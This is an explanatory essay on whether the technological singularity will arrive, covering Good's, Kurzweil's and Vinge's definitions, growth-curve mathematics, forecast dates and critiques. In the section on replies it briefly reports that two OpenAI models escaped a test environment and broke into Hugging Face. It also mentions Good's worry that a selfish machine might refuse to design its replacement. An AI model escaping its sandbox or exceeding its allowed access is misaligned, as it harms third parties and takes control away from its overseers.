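# Why the technological singularity might never arrive, and what that would imply about AI forecasts and the universe

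## What the singularity is, and what would count as its failure

The technological singularity is a predicted time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The term dates back to at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could cause this. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the word to the creation of minds greater than human. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA symposium, but it reached readers well outside it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience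 with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

These writers did not all predict the same thing, so "it will not happen" can mean different things too. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counted nine senses of "singularity" in the literature and sorted most of the discussion into three main groups.

### Three meanings

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described the singularity as an intelligence explosion. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell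 people how to control it. The argument depends on intelligence being both what the process produces and what drives it.

Kurzweil's version of the singularity is based on accelerating change and doesn't require a moment when machines take over their own design. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. He estimated that the rate of innovation doubles every ten years, which would bring about twenty thousand years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, in the twenty-first century. In his account, the singularity is the period when this change transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected people to merge with their machines along the way.

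In Vinge's version, the singularity is a limit on what people can foresee. Once greater-than-human minds drive events, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared the human view of that future to a flatworm's view of opera. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb, and he did not count that as a singularity.

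Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished these ideas in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. The modest claims support each other: technology feeds on itself, smarter minds would make the world stranger, and smarter minds could make still smarter ones. But the strong claims conflict. Extending a smooth curve of computing progress to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can see that far ahead. It also contradicts Good's claim, because progress should rise above the curve once machines replace human engineers.

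One meaning of the singularity can therefore fail while another holds. Suppose computing power doubles every year for a century, but human engineers still do the hardest parts of design. That would be the acceleration Kurzweil described without Good's intelligence explosion. Or suppose somebody builds a mind cleverer than any person, but it is no better than its makers at building a successor. That would be a singularity in Vinge's sense but not in Good's. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also distinguishes between an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Software improvements might be too weak to cause an explosion by themselves, but combined with improvements in chip technology and production they could still cause one, more slowly because new chip factories take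 a long time to build.

### Three growth curves

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Whether a growing quantity ever reaches such a point depends on how it grows.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If x₀ is the starting amount and d the doubling time, then

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty. The total becomes very large, but it is finite at every date. An exponential also has no point at which growth turns explosive, although Kurzweil described one as the "knee of the curve". The total grows by the same factor every decade, and rescaling the graph moves the apparent bend.

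Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so that its equation reaches infinity at a finite date T:

x(t) = C / (T − t)

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes an example from Yudkowsky of how this could happen. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. In the formula, C and T are both 4, so speed is 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and it is undefined at year four.

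A single equation covers both cases. Sandberg's survey writes the growth of knowledge as

dx/dt = g · x^φ

where g sets the pace and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the making of more. At φ = 1 the result is exponential. At φ = 2 it is the hyperbola above, and any value over 1 gives infinity at a finite date. Even φ = 1.1 is enough: a process that starts at a pace of one doubling a year would get there in a little over fourteen years. Below 1, growth goes on for ever while the doubling times lengthen. A small difference in an exponent that is hard to measure therefore separates a runaway from rather dull progress. Growth can also outpace every exponential and still stay finite at all dates, so acceleration by itself does not prove that a singularity lies ahead.

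Hardly anyone believes that growth will literally become infinite. Kurzweil said that growth rates would remain finite, and his *Epilogue* (2005) put the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. The computer scientist Ed Felten nevertheless began a series of sceptical posts with Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which dismissed the literal version and added that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had done so over the long run, as its growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that such a rise must end, but asked whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity. Christiano is right. Hyperbolic growth that stopped at a very high level would still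 have transformed the world, so the absence of an infinity cannot count as the singularity failing to arrive.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling L:

dx/dt = k · x · (1 − x/L)

Here k is the initial growth rate. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, then slows toward zero. If a quantity starts at 1, initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year and has a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve reaches 31 after five years, while the exponential reaches 32. After ten years the logistic curve is at 506 and the exponential at 1,024. After fifteen years they are at 970 and 32,768.

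### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A forecaster in year five whose measurements are accurate to within a few per cent cannot tell 31 from 32. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the equation. While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. Early data therefore determine the growth rate but carry almost no information about the ceiling. The paper also constructs S-curves that start to slow only at half the ceiling. Below that level, curves with different ceilings coincide exactly, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart.

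People fit S-curves anyway, and the fitted curves tend to flatten too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, also warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows.

There is already an example in AI. METR, a research non-profit, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading models and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. That is less than six months before the release of the newest model in their data, about where the bias would put it. They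 said that data alone could rule out neither curve, and they offered the fit more as a challenge to confident extrapolation than as a forecast. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, had METR's results up to May 2026, and the increase was still exponential, with no visible slowdown after the supposed turning point. None of this rules out a ceiling at a higher level, and extending the exponential indefinitely is also a guess.

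The unit of measurement also matters, because an apparent slowdown or runaway on a single measure may partly reflect how that measure is scaled. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

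### Five kinds of non-arrival

The singularity could fail to arrive because progress hits a ceiling near human ability or not far above it. A much higher ceiling wouldn't count as failure. Growth in a finite universe has to end somewhere, as Kurzweil acknowledged, and Hutter noted that today's computers are so far from physical limits that a planet converted into the best possible computer would pass for a singularity. Good evidence of a low ceiling would be several independent measures of progress well past the midpoints of their S-curves while money, computing power and research effort kept rising. A test with a top score of 100% can't provide this evidence, because its results must flatten even if ability keeps improving. The exhaustion of one method isn't enough either. In a model that Ge and colleagues built, overall ability is the product of separate S-curves, one for each technology,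 and it keeps growing roughly exponentially as long as new technologies arrive.

Progress could also continue without a runaway. This can be tested only once machines do most AI research, because steady growth before that point is compatible with either view. If doubling times after that point hold steady or lengthen, Good's loop is too weak to produce a runaway, even if the machines are far cleverer than people. This would refute the intelligence explosion, but it would barely weaken Kurzweil's case for acceleration and would quite possibly leave Vinge's limit on foresight intact.

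War, disaster, law or loss of interest could stop the process from outside. Hutter, following the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguished such obstacles from limits in intelligence itself, and thought disinclination was the most likely of them, though still not very likely. Vinge considered prohibition hopeless because automation brings such an advantage that a country which bans it lets somebody else get there first. If an outside obstacle were the cause, funding, chips or permission would be cut off before progress slowed, and progress would pick up again wherever the barrier lifted. Such a stop would not show whether a runaway had been possible.

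It is harder to tell whether a singularity is merely late. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but that doesn't make the mechanism he proposed any more or less plausible. If the singularity were merely late, the predicted date would pass while the underlying trends continued. But a forecaster can keep postponing the date unless they have said in advance what we should see in the meantime. Vinge did this in 1993, when he wrote that if the singularity was not going to develop, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design. Sceptics should be as specific, because a predicted slowdown without a date is just as hard to refute.

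Finally, the idea may have been too ill-defined to arrive or fail. Sandberg noted that some critics would drop the term. One of his nine senses even places the singularity at the midpoint of a logistic curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow. Growth that levels off at a modest height would include a singularity in that sense but rule one out in Good's. A definition is bad if people accept all the same measurements, disagree about whether the singularity has happened, and cannot name a fact that would change their minds. Vinge's definition is the most vulnerable to this problem because "unforeseeable" has no unit of measurement, though scoring forecasts would provide one. If detailed predictions that people made before superhuman machines arrived kept coming true long afterwards, there was no such limit on foresight.

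## The case for a singularity, its predicted dates, and the claim that it has begun

### Good's argument

Good had the core of his argument six years before the 1965 paper. Stafforini's *Irving John Good* quotes a 1959 report on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, in which Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought that whether it led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

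Set out in numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. People designed the machine itself, so it can design something better than itself.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, and it improves on itself by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process gathering speed.
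5. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the first two steps and then went almost directly to the explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow. He never spelled out the fourth step, which his argument needs most. A machine may be a better designer than its maker, but that doesn't determine how much better its own successor will be. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, the successor builds one 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is cleverer than the last, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first machine.

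Good himself noticed a different gap in 1962. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Good thought that nobcould design an ultraintelligent machine without a better understanding of how the brain works or how people think, but companies have built today's AI without waiting for that understanding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the technology as "more grown than made" in an Oxford lecture that he printed in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). Building AI this way supports Good's first premise, because ignorance of the brain turned out to be less of an obstacle than he feared, but it may weaken his fourth. If people and machines alike improve AI largely by trial and error, a cleverer designer still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

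### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's case for accelerating change rests on a law he set out four years before his book, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argued that both build on their own results. He argued that as a method becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money and effort into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Every method eventually exhausts its potential, but a "paradigm shift", a fundamental change of approach, then lets the growth continue.

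His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his reckoning, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The famous figure of twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century comes from simpler arithmetic. If the pace doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end, then the first decade contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is a little under 15,000. This difference hardly matters compared with the assumption that the pace doubles every decade, which can't be checked because "progress" has no agreed unit.

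Kurzweil's argument depends most on his premise about paradigm shifts. He supported it with the history of computing, in which electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and another technology to replace them. Four successful transitions are a decent record, but the law requires every transition to succeed, and none of the other premises explains where the next technology will come from. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil, presents the law as a claim that the trend makes the singularity inevitable. Four past transitions are not enough to show that, though they make it reasonable to bet that computing will find another method when it needs one.

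Kurzweil's argument also includes Good's loop, as a late stage of the process he describes. In a contribution to Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), a collection of short "laws" by scientists and writers, he said the acceleration would continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". If the loop is weak, his account of the past could still hold, but he would have much less reason to expect the fastest acceleration he predicts.

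### The record of dates

Believers have been predicting dates for the singularity for sixty years, and a few sceptics have too. The table includes two recent forecasts that are more about machine intelligence than the singularity itself. Electrek (2026) reports that Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, would arrive by 2025. By contrast, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, and says that if there is one, it won't come this decade.

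| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer with the power of a human brain by 2010 | The computing power arrived; human-level intelligence did not |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Surprised" if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Not before 2005; the later limit is four years off |
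| Hans Moravec, 1999 | Robots that reason as well as people by about 2040 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029, a merger of people and machines around 2045 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AGI by 2025 | Missed, then moved to 2026 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that designs its own successor without human help by December 2028 | Open |
| Gary Marcus, 2026 | No singularity in this decade | Open |

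Good gave only better-than-even odds, and forecasts like that should fail fairly often.

Moravec's first forecast shows that a forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about its results. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the brain and extended the hardware trend to predict when computers would match it. Hardware improved roughly as he predicted. By 2010 a laboratory could buy as much computing power as his estimate required, but nobody knew how to make it think.

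Vinge relied on the same trend, but more cautiously. He expected the software to take "lots of false starts", so he expected thinking machines only after hardware was well beyond the brain's. Vinge (1993) reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the biggest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. The whole forecast depended on the size of this hardware gap, and the two minorities' estimates of it differed by a factor of up to ten million. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, there might never be a singularity.

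When a predicted date passes or gets close, proponents sometimes move it, as Musk did. Forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes, but they need to give readers a reason for the new date. Electrek complains that Musk quietly postpones his after each miss. Kurzweil, by contrast, kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), nineteen years after he first published them together. The first of those dates is now about three years away, so readers will soon be able to check whether he was right.

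Proponents can also say that the change is gradual, so nobody should expect a visible break on any date, or that the singularity is already here. Since 2025, the heads of several AI companies have said both.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was the first head of a big laboratory to claim that the singularity had begun. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from behind which nothing can return. Altman did not define the singularity, but he described how it unfolds: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anybody expects. He pointed to scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and to the use of AI in AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive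 self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the current name for Good's loop. Altman acknowledged that this is different from a system updating its own code completely autonomously. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) defined the horizon more clearly than Altman did, as the point where AI begins to improve itself.

Altman did make a testable forecast. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and it did. By July 2026 he had dropped the black hole comparison and most of his hedging, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

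Musk had said much the same in January. LaPresse (2026) reported his statement that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as the moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". A few weeks later he seemed less sure how far along it was. When AI agents began posting to one another on a social network called Moltbook, Fortune (2026) quoted him as calling it "just the very early stages of the singularity". In July he again said "We are in the Singularity".

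Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, Albergotti (2026) asked him afterwards what he meant. Hassabis said that to him the word "means the era that we're in". He added that agents and coding tools were starting to work properly and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

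Clark gave the fullest account. At Oxford in May 2026 he asked how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity". In October he lectured to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, and in the text published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) he wrote in bold, "The singularity is here." He defined it as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, so that people find it hard to keep up. As evidence, he said that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science. AI systems had helped produce solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, in many cases supplying the core insight. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI was increasingly controlling laboratory equipment. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's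 first four years.

Clark quoted Vinge in support but defined the singularity differently. His definition doesn't mention minds greater than human, though Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Clark's definition is much closer to von Neumann's remark about ever faster progress, which Ulam recorded. Vinge cited that remark to say that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

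The singularity Clark announced in October isn't Good's version either, and Clark and his company, Anthropic, have been fairly open about that. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". Clark had told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a better than 60% chance of it by the end of 2028. He therefore still expected any intelligence explosion to lie ahead. His statements are consistent because "singularity" has two meanings, but most people who read the headline will not have distinguished them.

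### The replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, researchers at the University of Sydney, answered Altman within a week in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They took two conditions for a singularity from Vinge, that machines repeatedly improve themselves and that they exceed human intelligence, and argued that neither holds.

On the first point, Riemer and Peter noted that a language model is frozen once its training ends. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Riemer and Peter wrote that the models learned nothing from the experience and were identical afterwards. Producing a smarter model requires another training run, which people start.

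The point about frozen models is weaker than it looks, because Good's machine can design a successor without changing itself, just as parents can have children without rewriting their own genes. It matters more whether people or AI run the process of building successors. Riemer and Peter were right that people still did, and the companies largely agreed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, a survey of the declarations from August 2026, noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. How much of this work AI does is changing quickly.

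On the second condition, Riemer and Peter argued that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass people, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, no machine could ever meet the definition. Good's wording avoids the problem because his machine has to beat people at every intellectual activity, which can be judged one activity at a time without a common scale. Riemer and Peter also said that AI was still hopeless at some tasks any child can do. If so, AI had not met Good's condition in July 2026.

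Other critics set different tests. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Such independence is a sensible worry, but it is an extra requirement, because Good's machine was supposed to be docile and could still set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that AI could not keep learning, like a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

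Marcus raised the simplest objection in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, writing that none of the chief executives had defined the term and that Musk had been making similar claims since 2017. He is right that Altman had not defined it. Musk and Hassabis did offer definitions, though these may be of little use, and the one Clark gave in October is specific enough to dispute.

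### Could a gradual singularity fail to happen?

Altman's version is awkward, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed, because each new thing that AI learns to do can count as another sign that the singularity is arriving. Altman's own description of exponential progress makes the problem worse. He wrote that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true at every point on every exponential. Someone in 1926 who looked ahead to antibiotics, computers and Moon landings could equally have said that the singularity was happening bit by bit. If the description fits any year of steady growth, we cannot use it to tell whether a singularity is happening.

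Comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon doesn't help us check whether it has begun. Bostrom explained in The Week that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the horizon and notices nothing, although they can never come back. By analogy, perhaps we have already crossed. But physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, whatever the falling person feels. Nobody has an equation like that for AI, so if we accept the comparison, we should expect no evidence of a crossing and have no other way to check.

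Musk's claim of a "point of no return" would be false if people could still turn back. Marcus says they can: "we can perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". Neither man can prove he is right, because nobody has seriously tried to turn back. If the singularity is the era we're in, as Hassabis suggests, then we are in it by definition.

Clark's version, to his credit, could be proved wrong. He told the IMF that research productivity had been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew, and that the pace of science as a whole should now speed up, which economists can roughly measure. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the lecture, gives his company's figures for several scenarios. With no extra push from AI, the American economy would reach about $33.5 trillion in 2030, in 2025 prices. It would reach $34.1 trillion if AI had a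 modest effect and $36.3 trillion if the effect were substantial. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over complex scientific work and improves itself, and the economy reaches $44.4 trillion, 32.4% above the baseline. By then it is growing at 15.4% a year, fast enough to double in under five years. Such growth would be hard to miss, but these are scenarios, not forecasts, and if the economy reached $36 trillion, Anthropic could fairly say it had allowed for that too.

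His Oxford lecture also gave dates. He predicted that by April 2027 a team of people and AI would make a discovery that would later win a Nobel Prize, and that by that November companies run entirely by AI would earn tens of millions of dollars. In April 2028 two-legged robots would begin to do useful work alongside tradespeople, and in December 2028 AI systems would be able to design their successors. The revenue forecast is a good one because an accountant could check it. The Nobel forecast is poor because the committee often takes decades to award a prize. Only one forecast has fallen due so far, that by November 2026 AI would be "highly relevant" to advancing biology and potentially to the risk of bioweapons. Clark's own examples from biology probably satisfy the first half, but it is hard to imagine what would have proved it wrong.

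The claim that a gradual singularity has begun can therefore be proved wrong if it specifies a rate and a date. If research productivity is still falling at the end of 2030 and the American economy is still growing at about 2% a year, then Clark's singularity did not begin in 2026, even if AI has become much more capable. Research productivity is the better test of the two. Axios pointed out that even explosive progress inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, so slow economic growth alone would not disprove Clark's claim.

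### Faith, lifespans and money

Critics have long called the singularity a religion for engineers, or "the rapture of the nerds", and some proponents have described it in religious terms themselves. Vinge wrote of a universe "filled with benevolent gods". Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to act as "transcendent servants". Clark foresees "an age of confusing miracles", and he followed his Oxford lecture with a short story in which machines wake and heal a dying child whose parents had put her to sleep. Altman said he had been waiting for this his whole life.

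But the argument's resemblance to religion doesn't refute any of its premises. An argument doesn't become invalid because the person making it likes the conclusion, and not all of these people did. Good gave extermination as much prominence as Utopia. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and said he would sometimes have been more comfortable a thousand years away from the event. The resemblance does give some reason to doubt the predicted dates, because people who badly want or fear something are likely to see signs of it early and to keep believing after a date has passed, so readers should discount vague signs.

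A more specific accusation is that forecasters choose dates that let them live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, took colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched for each of them. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau: favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall around the latest date the predictor could still live to see.

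A larger collection of data does not support this story. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave usable dates. The dates were scattered widely on both sides of the forecasters' expected deaths. However, more than a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off to be tested soon.

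The best-known forecasters don't fit the law very well either. Their predicted dates put Good at 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Moravec at about 91 in 2040, and Vinge at 86 at the close of his window. Vinge died in 2024, with more than six years of it left. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045 if he lives that long. He expects medicine to keep him alive, so the law might hold in his case, but it is weaker if it has to rely on the forecaster's own views on medicine.

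Money is now a more plausible source of bias than mortality. Marcus regards outlandish claims as part of a chief executive's job. Electrek noted that Musk made his statements while Tesla's sales and earnings were falling. Axios called Anthropic's warnings "a positioning play" as well as a real admission. But financial interest doesn't reliably predict opinion. The Week reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

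### Sceptics who changed their minds

Some people came to expect superhuman machines reluctantly, so neither hope nor money explains their belief. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. For decades afterwards he openly scorned Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts. In a 2023 interview he said that his core beliefs were collapsing, that he now expected AI to eclipse humanity, and that he found this depressing. He gave no firm date, but thought it might happen in five years or twenty.

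In the same year, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, stopped believing that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more.

These reversals carry some weight because both men had reasons to resist them and changed their minds in response to particular results. Hofstadter had believed that real thought needs loops of a kind that language models seemed to lack, but the models, despite their simple design, then did things he had taken to require thought. He had also guessed that beating the best chess players would require general intelligence, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without it. These two surprises are good evidence that machines can do what experts rule out, which bears on the first of Good's premises. Hofstadter's change of mind has no bearing on the fourth, that each machine will improve the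 next by enough to keep the process accelerating.

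## The argument that all growth levels off

Kurzweil's 2005 book opens with charts of turning points in history, from the Big Bang to the internet, which get closer together toward the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, supplied the data for a central chart but thought Kurzweil had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that natural growth may look exponential at first but always levels off in an S-curve. He added that American GDP, computer chips and internet use were already slowing, and that society tends to rein in runaway trends, but his claim that the singularity is impossible rests on the S-curve. If every trend has a ceiling and the ceilings are close, Kurzweil's acceleration will end before 2045.

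### How close is the ceiling?

Modis used the logistic curve and asked when it visibly parts from the exponential it resembles at the start. Let p be the share of its ceiling that the S-curve has reached. By then the exponential stands at p/(1 − p) of the same ceiling, so

(exponential − S-curve) / S-curve = p / (1 − p)

When the S-curve is at 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is 11% higher. At 13% it is 15% higher, at 25% it is a third higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high. (Modis described these gaps as fractions of the final ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the S-curve's present level. The slip does not affect his argument.)

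Modis judged that most readers would find a gap of 15% unmistakable. A quantity at 13% of its ceiling can still grow to about 7.7 times its present size, which he rounded to seven. He interpreted Kurzweil's "knee" as the moment when a process that is still exponential begins to affect society seriously, and concluded that "at least a 7-fold increase" would remain from there. He thought that so little growth would not be alarming in any of the trends that were supposed to produce a singularity.

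Modis's conclusion needs a maximum for the ceiling, but "at least sevenfold" gives only a minimum. If the gap has just reached 15%, the ceiling is about 7.7 times the present level. If nobody can see a gap yet, the quantity is somewhere below 13% of its ceiling, which could be ten times the present level or ten billion times. The more closely a logistic trend still follows its exponential, the more room it has left to grow, so better measurements that found no gap would weaken his case further. If someone could detect a gap of 1% and found none, the ceiling would have to be at least 101 times the present level.

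Modis based his maximum on an analogy with biology. A seedling less than a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree can still be eaten by a rabbit or stepped on. He argued that, similarly, a process that has completed less than 10% of its growth cannot have a serious impact on society. Anything that already has such an impact must therefore be past 10%, and can grow at most tenfold from there. His historical cases roughly fit this rule. For example, American oil production became vital in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. Cumulative output was then about 7% of the ceiling he fitted.

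But a technology's effect on society depends on its actual size, not on its share of some future maximum. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) gives the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million, which transformed the world, though the two periods look identical on a logarithmic graph. A technology with a high enough ceiling could have that effect at a millionth of its maximum size.

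Modis's own population figures contradict his rule. The S-curve he fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below ten billion, while the one he fitted to the past two thousand years rises to 1.75 trillion around 2700. He put the error on that higher ceiling at up to 75%, but even then it is more than forty times the lower one. On the longer curve, the six billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of one per cent of the final total, yet they had certainly had a serious impact. Modis admitted that forecasts for 2700 belong more to fiction than to science. Still, he got two very different ceilings for the same quantity by changing the starting date.

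Modis also expected more growth in computing than the sevenfold figure suggests. He thought computing power would end up at least 25 powers of ten below Kurzweil's 10^50 operations per second, mostly because nobody would want more. That could still leave as much as 10^25, a billion times the 10^16 that Kurzweil estimated for a human brain. In a short comment printed with Modis's chapter, Vinge asked how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. Even a sevenfold ceiling would not prevent a singularity if threefold growth were enough. Vinge thought that a future without a singularity might be "the most bizarre outcome of all".

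### One curve after another

Kurzweil's comment, printed alongside Vinge's, was much angrier. He complained that Modis had borrowed the S-curve from his own book to attack a claim the book does not make. His law of accelerating returns already allows each computing technology to level off before the next takes over. He wrote that the number of transistors on a chip applies to only one such technology, and that the measure that matters is calculations per second per dollar, where he saw no slowdown. He added that GDP, road deaths and AIDS cases, which Modis had also discussed, are not information technologies.

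Kurzweil also pointed to software. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He calculated from the physics of computation that improvements of trillions of times were still to come.

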